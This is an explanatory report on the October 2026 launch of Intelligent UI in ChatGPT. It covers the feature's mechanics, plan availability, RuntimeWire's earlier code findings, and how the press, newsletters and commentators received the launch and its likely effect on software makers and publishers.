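# How the press and users received Intelligent UI in ChatGPT after its October 2026 launch

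## What did OpenAI add to ChatGPT in October 2026?

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. A user types or speaks a question, and a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, writes the reply. OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. On 7 October 2026, the company began moving ordinary ChatGPT conversations to a new generation of models, GPT-6, and released a feature called Intelligent UI with them. UI is short for user interface, the part of a program that a person sees and operates. Replies had been mostly text, but with Intelligent UI they can also contain graphics, charts, maps, forms and buttons. Some replies are small working tools, such as a calculator or a game, that the user can operate inside the conversation.

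Intelligent UI is a form of generative UI, in which a model composes a screen for each request as it arrives, instead of a designer drawing every screen in advance. In *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, an article for the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Wheatley (2026) compared the feature to the "Generative Interface" that Google had already introduced with its Gemini 3 model in November 2025. Wheatley thought OpenAI's version looked somewhat more colourful and heavier on graphics.

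### Answers before October

Aarush Selvan, a product manager at OpenAI, told reporters on launch day that ChatGPT had "predominantly been a text-based interface". Anyone who asked it to compare two mortgages got paragraphs, perhaps with headings or a table, and had to send another message to compare them using different numbers.

By the autumn of 2026, quite a few ChatGPT features already went beyond plain text. In *The shift from text to more dynamic AI experiences*, Fidji Simo described how OpenAI planned to make replies less dependent on it. People had liked canvas, an earlier writing tool, but Simo thought it pulled them out of the conversation. OpenAI was therefore working on writing blocks, which were drafts that users could edit in place, with options to suit the document, such as a PDF or Word download for a report. OpenAI added interactive flashcards on 22 September 2026, according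 to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Users could tap a card to flip it, mark it as known or as needing more practice, and shuffle the deck, which ChatGPT saved automatically in their library. A week later OpenAI let plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, show interactive panels and forms. On 1 October it added a "Try on" button to product listings for clothes.

In each of these cases, someone had decided in advance what the feature would look like and what it would do. A user who wanted something OpenAI had not built, such as a bill splitter for a dinner where two guests did not drink, usually got either a written calculation or code to run elsewhere. Intelligent UI addresses this gap.

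OpenAI had also changed the models behind ordinary conversations. Its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 6 August, announced a retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers, with a slider that sets how much thought goes into each response. Free users got GPT-5.6 Luna, unlimited text chats and a Think button for harder questions. The availability of Intelligent UI depends on the slider's setting.

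### What the new answers contain

In its 7 October note, OpenAI said ChatGPT's replies could now include side-by-side comparisons, diagrams, calculators, bill splitters and games. The model chooses the format without needing a special prompt, and it can still answer in simple text.

OpenAI showed two examples at its press briefing, both of which Wheatley described. In one, a user asked how to assemble a seven-speed bicycle. ChatGPT broke down the whole design, with a picture of each main part and a button that opened more detail about it. In the other, a user asked for a plan for a lamb roast. ChatGPT returned pictures of the dishes and a recipe that adjusted the ingredient quantities when the user changed the number of guests.

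The interface has to do more in the recipe demonstration than in the bicycle one. The buttons in the bicycle answer only control what is shown. The same material could have appeared as a long illustrated article, but with the buttons the user doesn't have to read it all at once. The recipe calculates the weight of lamb from the number of guests, and the calculation has to be right for every number the user might enter, including numbers nobody tried when the model wrote it. A reviewer can judge an answer like the bicycle one by looking at it, but has to use an answer that calculates something.

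Both examples came from OpenAI, which naturally picked cases that worked, but they show how the company meant the feature to be used. Selvan said at the briefing that the aim was to make "learning complex topics easier" and that, for everyday jobs such as planning a recipe or a trip, "the most helpful answers aren't just text".

ChatGPT answers more basic questions in text, but users can ask in a follow-up for an interactive version. According to OpenAI's help article *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people who use ChatGPT on the web can also reduce the visual elements by turning off the "Layout and visuals" setting. OpenAI warns that this does not bring back a text-only ChatGPT.

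### From a question to a working screen

OpenAI's description of the mechanism has three elements: a library of components, a compiler, and the training that GPT-6 received.

The component library is a set of ready-made interface parts. GPT-6 does not draw every button and chart from nothing; it assembles an answer from parts that already exist. Wheatley wrote that the models were "pretrained" on this library. In machine learning that word normally refers to the first and longest phase of training, on general text, and Wheatley may have meant only that the models had learned the components before release. (The outlet RuntimeWire had reported in August on an internal OpenAI system for interactive answers, GenUI, and on a catalogue of modules named Learning Blocks.)

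With a component library like this, developers can decide once how a slider looks and how it responds to touch on a small screen, and every answer that uses the slider benefits. The model handles what is specific to each request, such as which components to use, their order, their labels and numbers, and the rule that connects the user's input to the result. Most errors will probably occur in those choices too. An answer can have a working slider attached to the wrong formula and still look as finished as a correct one.

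OpenAI's compiler displays an interface while the model is still writing the code for it. A compiler is software that translates code from one form into another. Language models produce their output in small pieces, and although a reader can start on prose before it is finished, a half-written program often does nothing. The compiler lets users see the answer take shape instead of waiting for the model to finish the code.

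OpenAI says it trained its models on the content of an answer, its layout, and when to use interaction. It has also evaluated the interfaces the models generate. Deciding when to use interaction is more a matter of judgement than of skill. A map with buttons would get in the way of someone who only wants to know the capital of Peru, but someone who asks how a loan works may want to try out several example loans. Both questions are short and plainly worded, so the model has to infer from the subject and the earlier conversation whether a control would help.

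### An illustration: saving 200 a month

The following example is an illustration, not a test of ChatGPT. Suppose that someone asks how much they will have if they save 200 a month for 20 years. The currency makes no difference. If the money goes in at the end of each month and the interest compounds monthly, the final sum is

final sum = 200 × ((1 + r/12)^240 − 1) ÷ (r/12)

where r is the yearly interest rate and 240 is the number of monthly payments. At 5% a year the result is about 82,200. At 7% it is about 104,200. The saver has paid in 48,000 in both cases, so two percentage points of interest are worth some 22,000 by the end.

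A text answer has to use an assumed rate. It might give the total at 5% and add that returns vary, which is correct and enough for some readers. But the person asking does not know what the rate will be over 20 years, and a single figure does not show how much the total depends on it. A careful writer could add a table with three or four rates. A generated calculator lets the reader change the rate and see the new total, which is about 92,400 at 6%. The reader can also change the monthly payment or the number of years without asking a new question each time.

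The calculator also relies on assumptions that are easier to overlook than in a written explanation. If the formula added interest once a year, on that year's 2,400 of savings, the result at 5% would be about 79,400 instead of 82,200. Both figures are correct under slightly different assumptions, but a user who sees only a slider and a total can't tell which assumption the calculator uses unless the answer also states it in words.

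### Answers that begin before the thinking ends

GPT-6 brought a second change, which is easy to confuse with the compiler's work. Models that reason at length normally finish reasoning before they reply, so the user waits while they search the web or run a calculation. GPT-6 can start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, then add further findings without another prompt. OpenAI gave this change equal weight in its one-line summary of the launch, where it promised faster answers as well as visual and interactive ones.

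The compiler shortens the wait between the model writing something and the user seeing it, while early answering shortens the wait before the model starts writing. Someone planning a trip might read a first outline of the route while ChatGPT is still looking up opening hours, which would then appear below. But the reader cannot always take the first version as the full answer, since OpenAI describes what comes later as "more detail". Anyone timing the feature now needs to record when both the first useful line and the last addition appear, which may be some time apart.

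### Who got it, and when

ChatGPT has a Free plan, subscriptions for individuals (Go, Plus and Pro) and plans for organisations (Business and Enterprise). OpenAI began releasing Intelligent UI worldwide on 7 October to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, and scheduled Free and Go to follow from 8 October. That day, Tom's Guide announced in the headline of *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers* that free users would get the feature "starting today".

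| Plan | Release began | Model in OpenAI's launch note | Thinking levels, apart from Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, Go | 8 October | GPT-6 Luna | Instant, with a Think button |
| Plus | 7 October | GPT-6 Sol | Instant, Medium, High |
| Pro, Business | 7 October | GPT-6 Sol | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High |
| Enterprise | 7 October, subject to the administrator's settings | GPT-6 Sol | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High |

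Sol, Luna and Astra are models in the GPT-6 family. OpenAI presents Astra as its model for the most complex work, while Sol and Luna are for everyday use. OpenAI tells its business customers that Sol appears as "GPT-6" in the model menu.

The rules can look contradictory because "Pro" is the name of both a subscription and the highest thinking level, above Extra High. Intelligent UI works from Instant through Extra High, but not at the Pro level, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. A Pro subscriber therefore loses Intelligent UI, along with early answering, when they choose Pro thinking. Customers who pay for OpenAI's strongest chat model get its replies in the older style, even though free users with the smallest model were due to get the new one.

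At launch, only ChatGPT's Chat tab, which is for ordinary conversation, received Intelligent UI. The models did not change in Work, which is for longer tasks such as producing documents and spreadsheets, or in Codex, which is for software development.

The release was gradual even for paying users in the Chat tab. On 31 October OpenAI was still telling eligible subscribers that GPT-6 might not have reached their accounts. Those who had earlier picked GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on it until they changed the selection. The older desktop apps for macOS and Windows do not support Intelligent UI, and phone users need the latest version of the app. In large organisations, GPT-6 in Chat follows the workspace's existing setting for Sol, which an administrator can switch off, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

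Intelligent UI has no usage quota of its own, but the ordinary limits still apply, and ChatGPT may switch to another model when a subscriber reaches the limit for one of the thinking levels. Two people who typed the same question in mid-October could therefore get quite different kinds of reply. A test that doesn't state the plan, thinking level and app is harder to repeat.

### The models in Chat since November

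OpenAI has replaced some of these models since the launch. On 17 November it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in Work and Codex, saying "Regular Chat keeps its existing model choices." But by late November it was also bringing GPT-6.2 to Chat for the Instant, Medium, High and Extra High levels. The Pro level remains on GPT-6 Astra. At the beginning of December 2026, a paying user in the Chat tab who keeps the default has GPT-6.2 if they have received the update and GPT-6 Sol otherwise.

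In the same help article, OpenAI still describes Intelligent UI as a feature of "GPT-6 at Instant through Extra High" and does not mention GPT-6.2 in that passage. GPT-6.2 takes over exactly those levels, so it presumably has the feature too. Journalists who reviewed the feature in October used the earlier models, so the faults they found may no longer exist.

OpenAI's pages conflict on which model Free and Go users get. The launch note lists GPT-6 Luna. The help article, both at the end of October and a month later, lists GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August, and describes GPT-6 as rolling out to eligible paid accounts. OpenAI may never have updated those lines, since the article still describes GPT-5.6 Luna as "becoming" the default for free users, a change that dates from August. Or the release to free accounts may have gone more slowly than OpenAI promised in the launch note. The discrepancy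 affects most of the people who use ChatGPT without paying, and a free user's report of getting only text is weak evidence about Intelligent UI unless it is clear which model wrote the reply.

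## What did RuntimeWire report in August, and did the launch bear it out?

On 26 August 2026, six weeks before OpenAI released Intelligent UI, the outlet RuntimeWire reported that the company had an internal system for interactive answers. RuntimeWire had reverse engineered the desktop code of Codex, OpenAI's software development tool, working out the program's design from the finished product without the developers' original files.

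RuntimeWire reported that the system was named GenUI. It could embed widgets, small interactive elements such as charts or forms, in ChatGPT's answers, and the widgets could refresh after ChatGPT had answered. RuntimeWire also found a list of 467 versioned interactive modules called Learning Blocks, on subjects ranging from physics and finance to cooking and CPR.

In August, RuntimeWire inferred that OpenAI was preparing to build interactive answers into ChatGPT and that outside developers had no comparable way to do this. Its report did not establish the name Intelligent UI, a link to GPT-6 or the October launch date. RuntimeWire acknowledged these gaps in an October article comparing that report with the launch.

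### What the code of a released program can show

Installing a desktop program puts the company's files on the user's computer, where a person with the right skills can slowly read at least some of them. Developers usually compress code before release, which removes their comments and shortens many names, but on-screen text, the addresses the program contacts and the labels of its features tend to survive. A list of several hundred named modules is fairly hard to misread. RuntimeWire's method was well suited to showing that OpenAI's developers had made such a list and had written code to display widgets.

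The method is much less reliable for predicting what users would eventually get. Companies often ship a feature's code long before its release and keep it switched off from their servers, which lets them turn it on for a few accounts at a time without an app update. Some features are never turned on. A module on the list could be ready for use or just an empty placeholder. The version numbers suggest that the developers revised the modules, or at least expected to, but a company can revise something for months and still not release it.

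Code can also outlast the feature it was written for. On 9 July OpenAI stopped people from starting new group chats in ChatGPT but let existing groups continue for the time being, so the app presumably still needed the code that displays them. Someone who found that code in August and had missed the announcement might have concluded that OpenAI was about to launch group chats. Even announced plans can change. In late October OpenAI cancelled a cut to the usage allowance on one of its Pro subscriptions, a month after telling customers about the cut by email.

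The gaps in the August report are to be expected in this kind of work. ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's servers, and the program on the user's computer mostly sends messages and displays the replies. It can contain all the code needed to draw a widget without identifying the model that will trigger it. OpenAI did not introduce its first GPT-6 model, Astra, until 3 September, eight days after RuntimeWire published. A product name and launch date may exist only in internal documents, or the company may not have chosen them yet.

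RuntimeWire found lessons on cooking and CPR in Codex, a tool for programmers, probably because OpenAI had merged its apps. According to OpenAI's notes for 9 July, the company combined Chat, Work and Codex in one desktop app. People who already had the Codex app received the new one as an ordinary update. If RuntimeWire examined a version from after that date, some of the code it read may have been for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. That would also fit the October release, which brought Intelligent UI to the Chat tab but not to Codex.

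### How much was already public

By late August, OpenAI had been adding interactive material to answers for several months, and some of it looked much like what RuntimeWire found.

On 10 March, OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the closest public counterpart to the Learning Blocks, a set of interactive modules for more than 70 concepts. When a user asked about one of these concepts, ChatGPT could explain it and show a module where the user could change the variables in a formula and see the effect on the graph and the result. One of OpenAI's suggested prompts asked how PV = nRT works, the equation relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Most of the other examples also came from school and college courses, such as Ohm's law, the Pythagorean theorem and the volume of a cone. The list also included compound interest. OpenAI offered the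 modules to every logged-in user and said it planned to add more subjects.

The 467 Learning Blocks may be OpenAI's March collection five months later. Both are sets of interactive modules arranged by subject, and both cover physics and some finance. If so, the collection had grown more than sixfold, but the counts may not be comparable because OpenAI counted concepts and RuntimeWire counted modules, and a single concept could need several modules. Cooking and CPR are new subjects, since OpenAI's published examples in March were all from mathematics and science. Their addition suggests that the developers were thinking about practical skills as well as coursework.

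On 8 June OpenAI then added interactive bar, line, pie and scatter charts to ChatGPT's answers, which could appear on request or when a chart would make a comparison easier to follow. So ChatGPT could already add one kind of interactive element without being asked, four months before Intelligent UI extended this to many kinds. On 4 August OpenAI added plugins for schools and universities that could produce interactive explanations from a student's course materials. On 10 August ChatGPT began showing available restaurant tables in its replies, and users could select a time to book one.

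Interactive quizzes followed on 14 August, on all consumer plans. Four days later, TechRadar published Eric Hal Schwartz's *I tried ChatGPT's new interactive quizzes on 5 subjects*. Schwartz chose subjects that felt reasonably familiar, began with the history of AI, and asked for something harder than very basic questions. The quizzes soon exposed gaps in what Schwartz knew. This is one person's experience, and the result depends on ChatGPT having marked the answers correctly. The article does show that people had to ask for a quiz in August, and that Schwartz also had to specify the difficulty.

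The August quizzes and September flashcards updated features that ChatGPT already had in some form by the spring. In March, OpenAI mentioned quizzes as an existing aid for exam preparation. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT dynamic visual explanations introduce interactive learning tools*, which covered the March release, also mentioned QuizGPT, a ChatGPT tool for making flashcards and self-tests.

The most relevant of these notices appeared on 21 August, five days before RuntimeWire's report. OpenAI said that on the web "interactive content generated by ChatGPT" could now begin to appear while ChatGPT was still creating it. In October OpenAI said its compiler did much the same for Intelligent UI. OpenAI did not name the software in the August notice, so it may or may not have been an early version of that compiler. Either way, anyone who read the release notes that week knew that ChatGPT generated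 interactive content and that OpenAI was working to make it appear sooner.

RuntimeWire's report went further than these notices in three ways. It described a named, general system, whereas OpenAI had announced features one at a time. It also said that widgets could refresh later and that there were 467 modules.

### The findings beside the October launch

| RuntimeWire's August report | OpenAI's October launch | Outcome |
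|---|---|---|
| Widgets embedded in answers | Charts, forms, calculators and games in answers | Matched |
| An internal system called GenUI | A feature called Intelligent UI | Similar purpose; OpenAI's release note does not mention GenUI |
| Widgets that could refresh after delivery | No such ability in the release note | Not shown |
| 467 Learning Blocks | No mention of Learning Blocks in the release note | Not shown |
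| Subjects including physics, finance, cooking and CPR | Demonstrations on wing lift, personal finance and recipes | Overlap, except for CPR |
| Code found in the Codex desktop app | Release in the Chat tab only | Compatible if the two share code |

RuntimeWire's report matched the launch most clearly on interactive elements in answers, but this is the least surprising match because ChatGPT already had them when the report was published. RuntimeWire deserves more credit for reporting a general system. In October, OpenAI released a single feature that chooses among many formats and can make a tool for an unusual request. That is closer to what RuntimeWire described than the separate releases of charts, quizzes and lessons that an observer could have expected in August.

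But the code could also have been for other features OpenAI released. On 22 September it released flashcards, which users could make from their own uploaded notes and which would fit with a catalogue of Learning Blocks. A week later it introduced Pages, shared documents to which ChatGPT can add interactive content. The order of events isn't enough to tell whether RuntimeWire found early code for Intelligent UI, for one of these features, or for software they all share.

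The overlap in subjects is also weak evidence. At the press briefing, Aarush Selvan of OpenAI gave the example of a college student who asks how an aeroplane wing generates lift, and ChatGPT produced a series of diagrams. The company also showed recipes, a map for a multi-day hike and a personal finance calculator. Physics, food and money all appear in RuntimeWire's account of the Learning Blocks, but almost any company would pick them to demonstrate such a feature. A demonstration of the CPR lesson that RuntimeWire mentioned would have been stronger evidence.

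### Prepared modules and generated tools

The Learning Blocks are also hard to match with Intelligent UI because a catalogue of modules works differently from a generator of interfaces. With a catalogue, the developers build a module on a topic such as compound interest and can test it before anyone sees it. The model then has to recognise that a question is about compound interest and retrieve the module, perhaps with the user's own numbers filled in. Everyone who asks gets the same formula and controls, so an error in the formula affects all of them and one correction fixes it.

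The component library behind Intelligent UI holds only general parts and no ready-made lessons. This lets ChatGPT answer requests that no developer anticipated, but nobody has tested the particular combination of parts that a user receives.

ChatGPT could use a prepared module when it has a suitable one and generate an interface when it does not. There is a strong case for using a prepared module to teach CPR, because a medically trained person can review a fixed lesson once, while a newly generated one could give the wrong rate for chest compressions in an emergency. A catalogue of prepared modules would be of little use for splitting a dinner bill. OpenAI has not said whether Intelligent UI draws on prepared modules. If it does, the Learning Blocks could already be in use without users seeing the name.

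### Widgets that refresh

Of the ways an answer can change on the screen, only a refresh after delivery fits RuntimeWire's finding well. A widget that did this would presumably fetch new information once the answer was complete, so a weather panel requested on Monday could show Tuesday's forecast on Tuesday. OpenAI's lamb recipe changes with the number of guests, but it only recalculates from figures it already contains. An answer that GPT-6 begins early changes while the model is still working on it.

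This requires more than a chart does, because the widget has to stay connected to its data source and have permission to use it. Something has to trigger each new request, such as a timer or the user reopening the conversation. The new data has to fit a layout the model designed around older figures. And because a stale panel looks just like a current one, the user needs some sign that the numbers are out of date if the source stops responding.

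OpenAI promised nothing of this kind in its 7 October release note. A Formula 1 tool that one reviewer generated did not update, but one result cannot show that ChatGPT lacks the ability altogether. OpenAI may have kept the code for a later release or for particular kinds of data, or it may have dropped the idea.

### Were outside developers shut out?

RuntimeWire's inference about outside developers needs some qualification. OpenAI's *Custom UX*, a guide for developers whose software runs inside ChatGPT, offers an optional library of ready-made buttons, cards, input controls and layout parts that match ChatGPT's style. Developers can also have ChatGPT open a separate panel for more detail. The guide advises them to check whether each such function is available and to provide an alternative, since the program displaying their interface may not support it.

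Outside developers therefore have a public way to put interactive screens in a conversation, and the plugin panels of late September, which came after RuntimeWire's report, expanded it. The guide's library gives developers parts for screens they design themselves. With Intelligent UI, the model designs the screen, for any subject, and the user does not have to connect another company's service first. RuntimeWire's inference holds if "comparable" means having ChatGPT compose an interface in that way, but it is too strong if the word means any interactive interface.

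The guide's sample code also uses the word "widget" for screens made by outside developers. Anyone who finds the word in the ChatGPT desktop app's code has to work out whether it refers to those screens or to something ChatGPT generates.

### Who has checked the report?

RuntimeWire's October article reviews its own scoop, and the outlet has an interest in having been early and right. Its admissions about the name, the model and the date are believable partly because they go against that interest. Its judgement of what matched the launch deserves more caution, although anyone can check the main points against OpenAI's release notes.

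Those notes confirm that ChatGPT now produces interactive answers, but not the GenUI name, the refreshing widgets or the number 467. RuntimeWire remains the only source for those details, as no other outlet appears to have published its own examination of the code. The claims are easier to check than a leak from an anonymous employee, because OpenAI distributed the code to its users. Another investigator with a copy of the app from late August could look for the list and count the modules. The current version would be less reliable for this check, because OpenAI may have since added, renamed or removed modules.

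## What did the first news reports say, and who had tried the feature?

The first reports on Intelligent UI appeared within hours of OpenAI's announcement on 7 October 2026, while the company was still turning the feature on for the first paying users. Reporters relied mostly on what OpenAI had published and shown at its press briefing. By the end of the week, commentators were predicting trouble for websites, software companies and even the iPhone, and they too based their arguments on the announcement.

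Few of these writers seem to have used the feature. Technology sites often advertise a test in the headline, as in TechRadar's *Forget downloading apps*, for which a writer later had ChatGPT build six small apps. None of the launch headlines in the table below mentions a test, though a reporter could have tried a few prompts and described them further down. *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT to Stop Looking Like a Chatbot* (Dellinger, 2026), published on the technology site Gizmodo, uses only examples from OpenAI. Dellinger also wrote that simple questions would "supposedly" still get plain text, which suggests Dellinger was repeating OpenAI's claim.

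### What the reports led with

Gizmodo's article appeared on the afternoon of the launch. Less than half an hour later, Search Engine Journal, a trade site for people who try to get websites noticed in search results, published *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers* (Southern, 2026). The technology site Engadget followed the next morning with *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026). In India, the Free Press Journal published *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* (Kanchwala, 2026). The Turkish technology site CHIP Online ran two articles on the same day.

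| Report | Outlet | Published (US Eastern time) | Led with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dellinger | Gizmodo | 7 October, 5:15 pm | The end of long text replies |
| Southern | Search Engine Journal | 7 October, 5:42 pm | GPT-6 and Intelligent UI together |
| Wheatley | SiliconANGLE | 7 October, 8:49 pm | More visual and interactive replies |
| Moon | Engadget | 8 October, 4:45 am | GPT-6 reaching every plan |
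| Tom's Guide | Tom's Guide | 8 October | Interactive answers, with free access |
| Kanchwala | Free Press Journal, India | 8 October | GPT-6 for all users, then Intelligent UI |

The reports differ mainly in what they put first. Moon led with the model and then mentioned the visual replies, while Dellinger and Wheatley did the reverse. Both choices are reasonable, because OpenAI changed the model and the look of the answers on the same day. This also makes early reactions harder to interpret. Someone who liked ChatGPT better in the second week of October may have liked the charts, or may have been getting better answers from GPT-6.

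Amanda Caswell began the Tom's Guide article by complaining that even after a useful text reply, the reader has to work out which parts apply to them and then ask another question. This complaint is about the old ChatGPT, so it explains why someone might want Intelligent UI but doesn't show that the feature helps.

Three of these outlets stressed that free users would get GPT-6. They were reporting OpenAI's schedule, and their headlines may have been premature because it is unclear which model free accounts received.

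### Coverage in Turkey and India

Coverage outside the United States had much the same emphasis. CHIP Online's *ChatGPT'de GPT-6 dönemi başladı* ("The GPT-6 era has begun in ChatGPT", 2026) reported the model's arrival in ordinary chat and noted in its summary that the release would be gradual. The site's other article, *ChatGPT'nin arayüzü değişiyor* (2026), treated the changing interface as a separate story, which Engadget's headline had not done, and described charts, maps and calculators made for a particular question.

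Kanchwala's summary for Indian readers covered the graphics and forms, as well as OpenAI's claims of faster responses and stronger safety. Kanchwala described the launch as extending GPT-6 beyond paying users to "Free and Go subscribers", although Go is a cheaper paid plan. OpenAI had announced a worldwide release, and the Turkish and Indian summaries gave no separate local dates.

A local test would have been more informative than another account of the announcement. Maps and trip plans depend on how much the model knows about a place, and a generated form has to fit the language its user reads. OpenAI's demonstrations of a bicycle and a roast dinner show little about either.

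### The bicycle and the lamb roast

Dellinger and Wheatley illustrated the feature with the same two OpenAI demonstrations, the seven-speed bicycle and the lamb roast, although OpenAI had others, such as the wing diagrams and the hiking map. Both writers contrasted the new replies with a "wall of text", a phrase that Tom's Guide also used. They also both explained the component library, told readers they could ask for an interactive version, and found the feature "reminiscent" of Google's Generative Interface.

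Wheatley's article came out three and a half hours after Dellinger's. Both writers could easily have thought of the comparison to Google's feature separately, since it was an obvious one. But the articles have too much in common to count as two independent assessments of Intelligent UI.

Wheatley reported more from the briefing, including Selvan's remarks, and suggested that the new replies might make ChatGPT more accessible and widen its appeal. Wheatley noted that Selvan had not said this directly. The guess is plausible, since a diagram may help someone who struggles with long paragraphs. But a screen full of small controls can also be harder to use, such as for a blind person whose software reads the page aloud. Only a test with such users would show which effect is larger.

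According to Wheatley, the user in the bicycle example had asked how to put the bicycle together, but neither account of the demonstration mentions instructions on which part to fit first, which tools to use or how tight to make the bolts. These may have been behind the buttons, which a reporter with access could have checked by pressing them.

The lamb recipe raises a similar doubt. The quantities of ingredients changed with the number of guests, but cooking times don't grow in proportion. Twice as many guests need about twice as much meat, while the roasting time depends on whether the cook buys one thicker joint or two of the original size. A recipe that adjusted only the ingredients could therefore give the wrong roasting time. Dellinger noticed that OpenAI's own image generator had apparently made the pictures of the dishes. If so, they show roughly what such a meal looks like, but they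 aren't evidence that anyone has made the recipe.

### Dellinger's doubts

Dellinger gave more of an opinion than most of the launch coverage did. Dellinger wrote that Google's Generative Interface had attracted a lot of attention when it came out but had not really set Google apart from its competitors, and suggested that OpenAI might have more luck.

This was useful context because Google's feature had been available for almost eleven months, which gave some indication of how much such an interface matters commercially. But it is weak evidence of how useful the interface is, because people choose a chatbot for many reasons, including price, habit and the quality of its answers. A feature can also help a product's existing users without drawing anyone away from a rival, especially if rivals then copy it.

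Dellinger also warned that Intelligent UI could use up people's tokens faster. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often measure usage in them. The code for a calculator can run longer than a paragraph of explanation, but the component library should shorten what the model has to write. A person who can move the slider may also not need to send three more messages. Dellinger gave no measurements, and the result probably varies a lot by task. Subscribers mainly need to know whether they will reach their plan's ordinary limits sooner, which a reviewer could test by doing the same week's work with and without generated tools.

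The other warning was about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Dellinger thought visual elements created new opportunities for them. A written answer about a bicycle might give a part the wrong name, but an illustrated one could also point the label at the wrong place, draw a chain that connects to nothing, or open the wrong text when the user presses a button. This was a reasonable prediction for the reviewers to test, but Dellinger reported no actual case.

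Earlier that week, OpenAI had announced advertisements with images in ChatGPT's responses. Dellinger saw both launches as part of a general move towards visual material, and joked about the advertisements coming first. Dellinger did not suggest in the article that generated tools would carry advertising.

### Would generated tools hurt software companies?

On launch day, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI's Intelligent UI turns ChatGPT into a live app builder* (2026), a short item on a news site for investors, predicted that the immediate pressure would fall on companies whose main product is a polished dashboard (a screen that gathers important figures in one place) or a purpose-built form. It argued that if customers can describe what they need and have ChatGPT produce a working version in seconds, they can leave those companies more easily. Each ability that OpenAI adds would lower these "switching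 costs" further.

24/7 Wall St. listed only one source, a post on X by Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The post announced the feature but did not mention software companies. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the post had drawn more than 21,500 impressions, and took this as a sign that the market and the technology community had quickly grasped the launch's significance. An impression means only that the post appeared on someone's screen. The article named no company that had lost a customer or whose shares had fallen. That is unsurprising a few hours after a launch, but it leaves the prediction without evidence.

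The reasoning about switching costs also overlooks what software does besides display charts and forms. A sales dashboard, for example, might connect to a company's records, control which employees can see which figures, and show everyone in a meeting the same numbers. Replacing it would mean rebuilding all of this. A chart that ChatGPT draws for one employee replaces only the drawing, which was probably already the easiest part to replace. Similarly, a clinic that registers patients online needs a way to send them the form and somewhere safe to keep their answers.

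The argument is stronger for tools that people use once and then forget, such as tip calculators, unit converters and loan calculators. They hold no records and need no training, so users can leave easily. Their makers depend on people finding them at the right moment, and someone already talking to ChatGPT may never look for them. Many of these tools are free web pages, so their makers would lose visitors and advertising income rather than contracts.

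24/7 Wall St. advised investors to watch how widely OpenAI released the feature and whether it extended to other companies' products. OpenAI had already announced in its launch note that the feature covered every plan. Other companies had been able to show interactive panels and forms in ChatGPT through plugins since late September. A dashboard company could use a plugin to put its own screen, with its customers' real figures, inside the conversation. Some of the vendors that 24/7 Wall St. expected ChatGPT to squeeze could therefore use it to reach customers.

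### Siegler's apps on demand

M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, made a much more ambitious forecast two days after the launch. In *AI as UI • The Datacenter NIMBY Problem*, Siegler (2026) thought Intelligent UI might end up "a subtly bigger deal" than Dots, OpenAI's AI assistant. By 2026, exchanging messages with AI seemed almost comically simple to Siegler, who still understood why most people use it that way. Language models began with text, and a chat window is a gentle introduction to a technology that frightens some people.

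Siegler called OpenAI's first examples simple but was interested in the possibility that an AI might eventually write every part of an interface as a person needs it. For example, someone who uploaded tax documents could get a "2027 Tax App" that lasted only until the job was done. Apple has had trouble persuading developers to make apps for its Vision Pro headset, and Siegler asked whether Apple's assistant, Siri, could generate the missing interfaces instead. Smart glasses and voice devices might benefit even more, since few developers write apps for them. Siegler thought this might be how something "eventually" disrupts the iPhone.

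Siegler presented these ideas as speculation, phrasing many as questions, and supported them with OpenAI's announcement rather than a test of the feature. The released version is quite different from the forecast, since GPT-6 works from OpenAI's component library inside a chat window on a computer or phone.

The Vision Pro idea also requires companies to give the AI access to their services. An app for a bank or a film service is useful because it reaches the customer's account or the company's films. Siri could draw a good set of buttons for a film service, but it couldn't play any films unless the service gave it access. A company that has declined to make a headset app because of the cost might welcome this arrangement, but one that wants to control how customers see its products might not.

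The tax app would be difficult in a different way, because it would have to read the documents correctly, apply the right year's rules and produce something a tax office accepts. As with other generated tools, nobody would have tested it before its one user relied on it.

Siegler also imagined websites built first for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. The site would supply information and services to the agent, and an AI would create a visual page only when a human asked to see one. This might work well for shops, which earn money from sales, but sites that depend on readers for their income would need another source.

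### Would websites lose visitors?

Search Engine Journal's readers work to bring people to websites, so they have an obvious interest in this question. Southern's summary covered the new visuals and tools and noted that Free and Go users would start getting them the next day. On 11 October, SEOFOMO's *The top AI Search & SEO Updates of the Week* (2026), a newsletter for the same trade with more than 46,000 readers, instead noted that OpenAI reported better answers from web searches and responses that started sooner. It called the launch another development to watch in how people find and interact with information.

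Better search answers could increase or reduce visits to websites. More people may visit if ChatGPT finds more relevant pages and shows them clearly, but fewer have a reason to if it extracts more of what they wanted from those pages.

Karo, who writes the newsletter Product with Attitude, made the fullest case for worry. In *OpenAI Just Turned AI Answers Into Tools*, Karo (2026) welcomed the feature as a user but expected it to become one of the year's consequential changes for publishers. Karo distinguished three ways publishers can lose a visitor. In what Karo called link displacement, a person asks a chatbot and never opens a search engine or website. In answer displacement, the person searches, but an AI summary answers the question before they open a result. In interface displacement, which is new, the person gets a working tool inside the answer, tries some numbers and leaves.

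Karo gave the example of a user asking how many paying subscribers writers on Substack, a newsletter service, gain each month. ChatGPT might find reports by individual writers and cite them in a text answer, and some readers would follow the links. If it turned the same figures into a chart, the reader could compare the writers without opening any of their articles. Karo acknowledged that a chart has room for links to its sources, but worried that readers wouldn't need even visible links once they had the chart.

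Karo cited a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults, with data from March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary Google result in 8% of visits where Google showed an AI summary and in 15% where it did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits with a summary.

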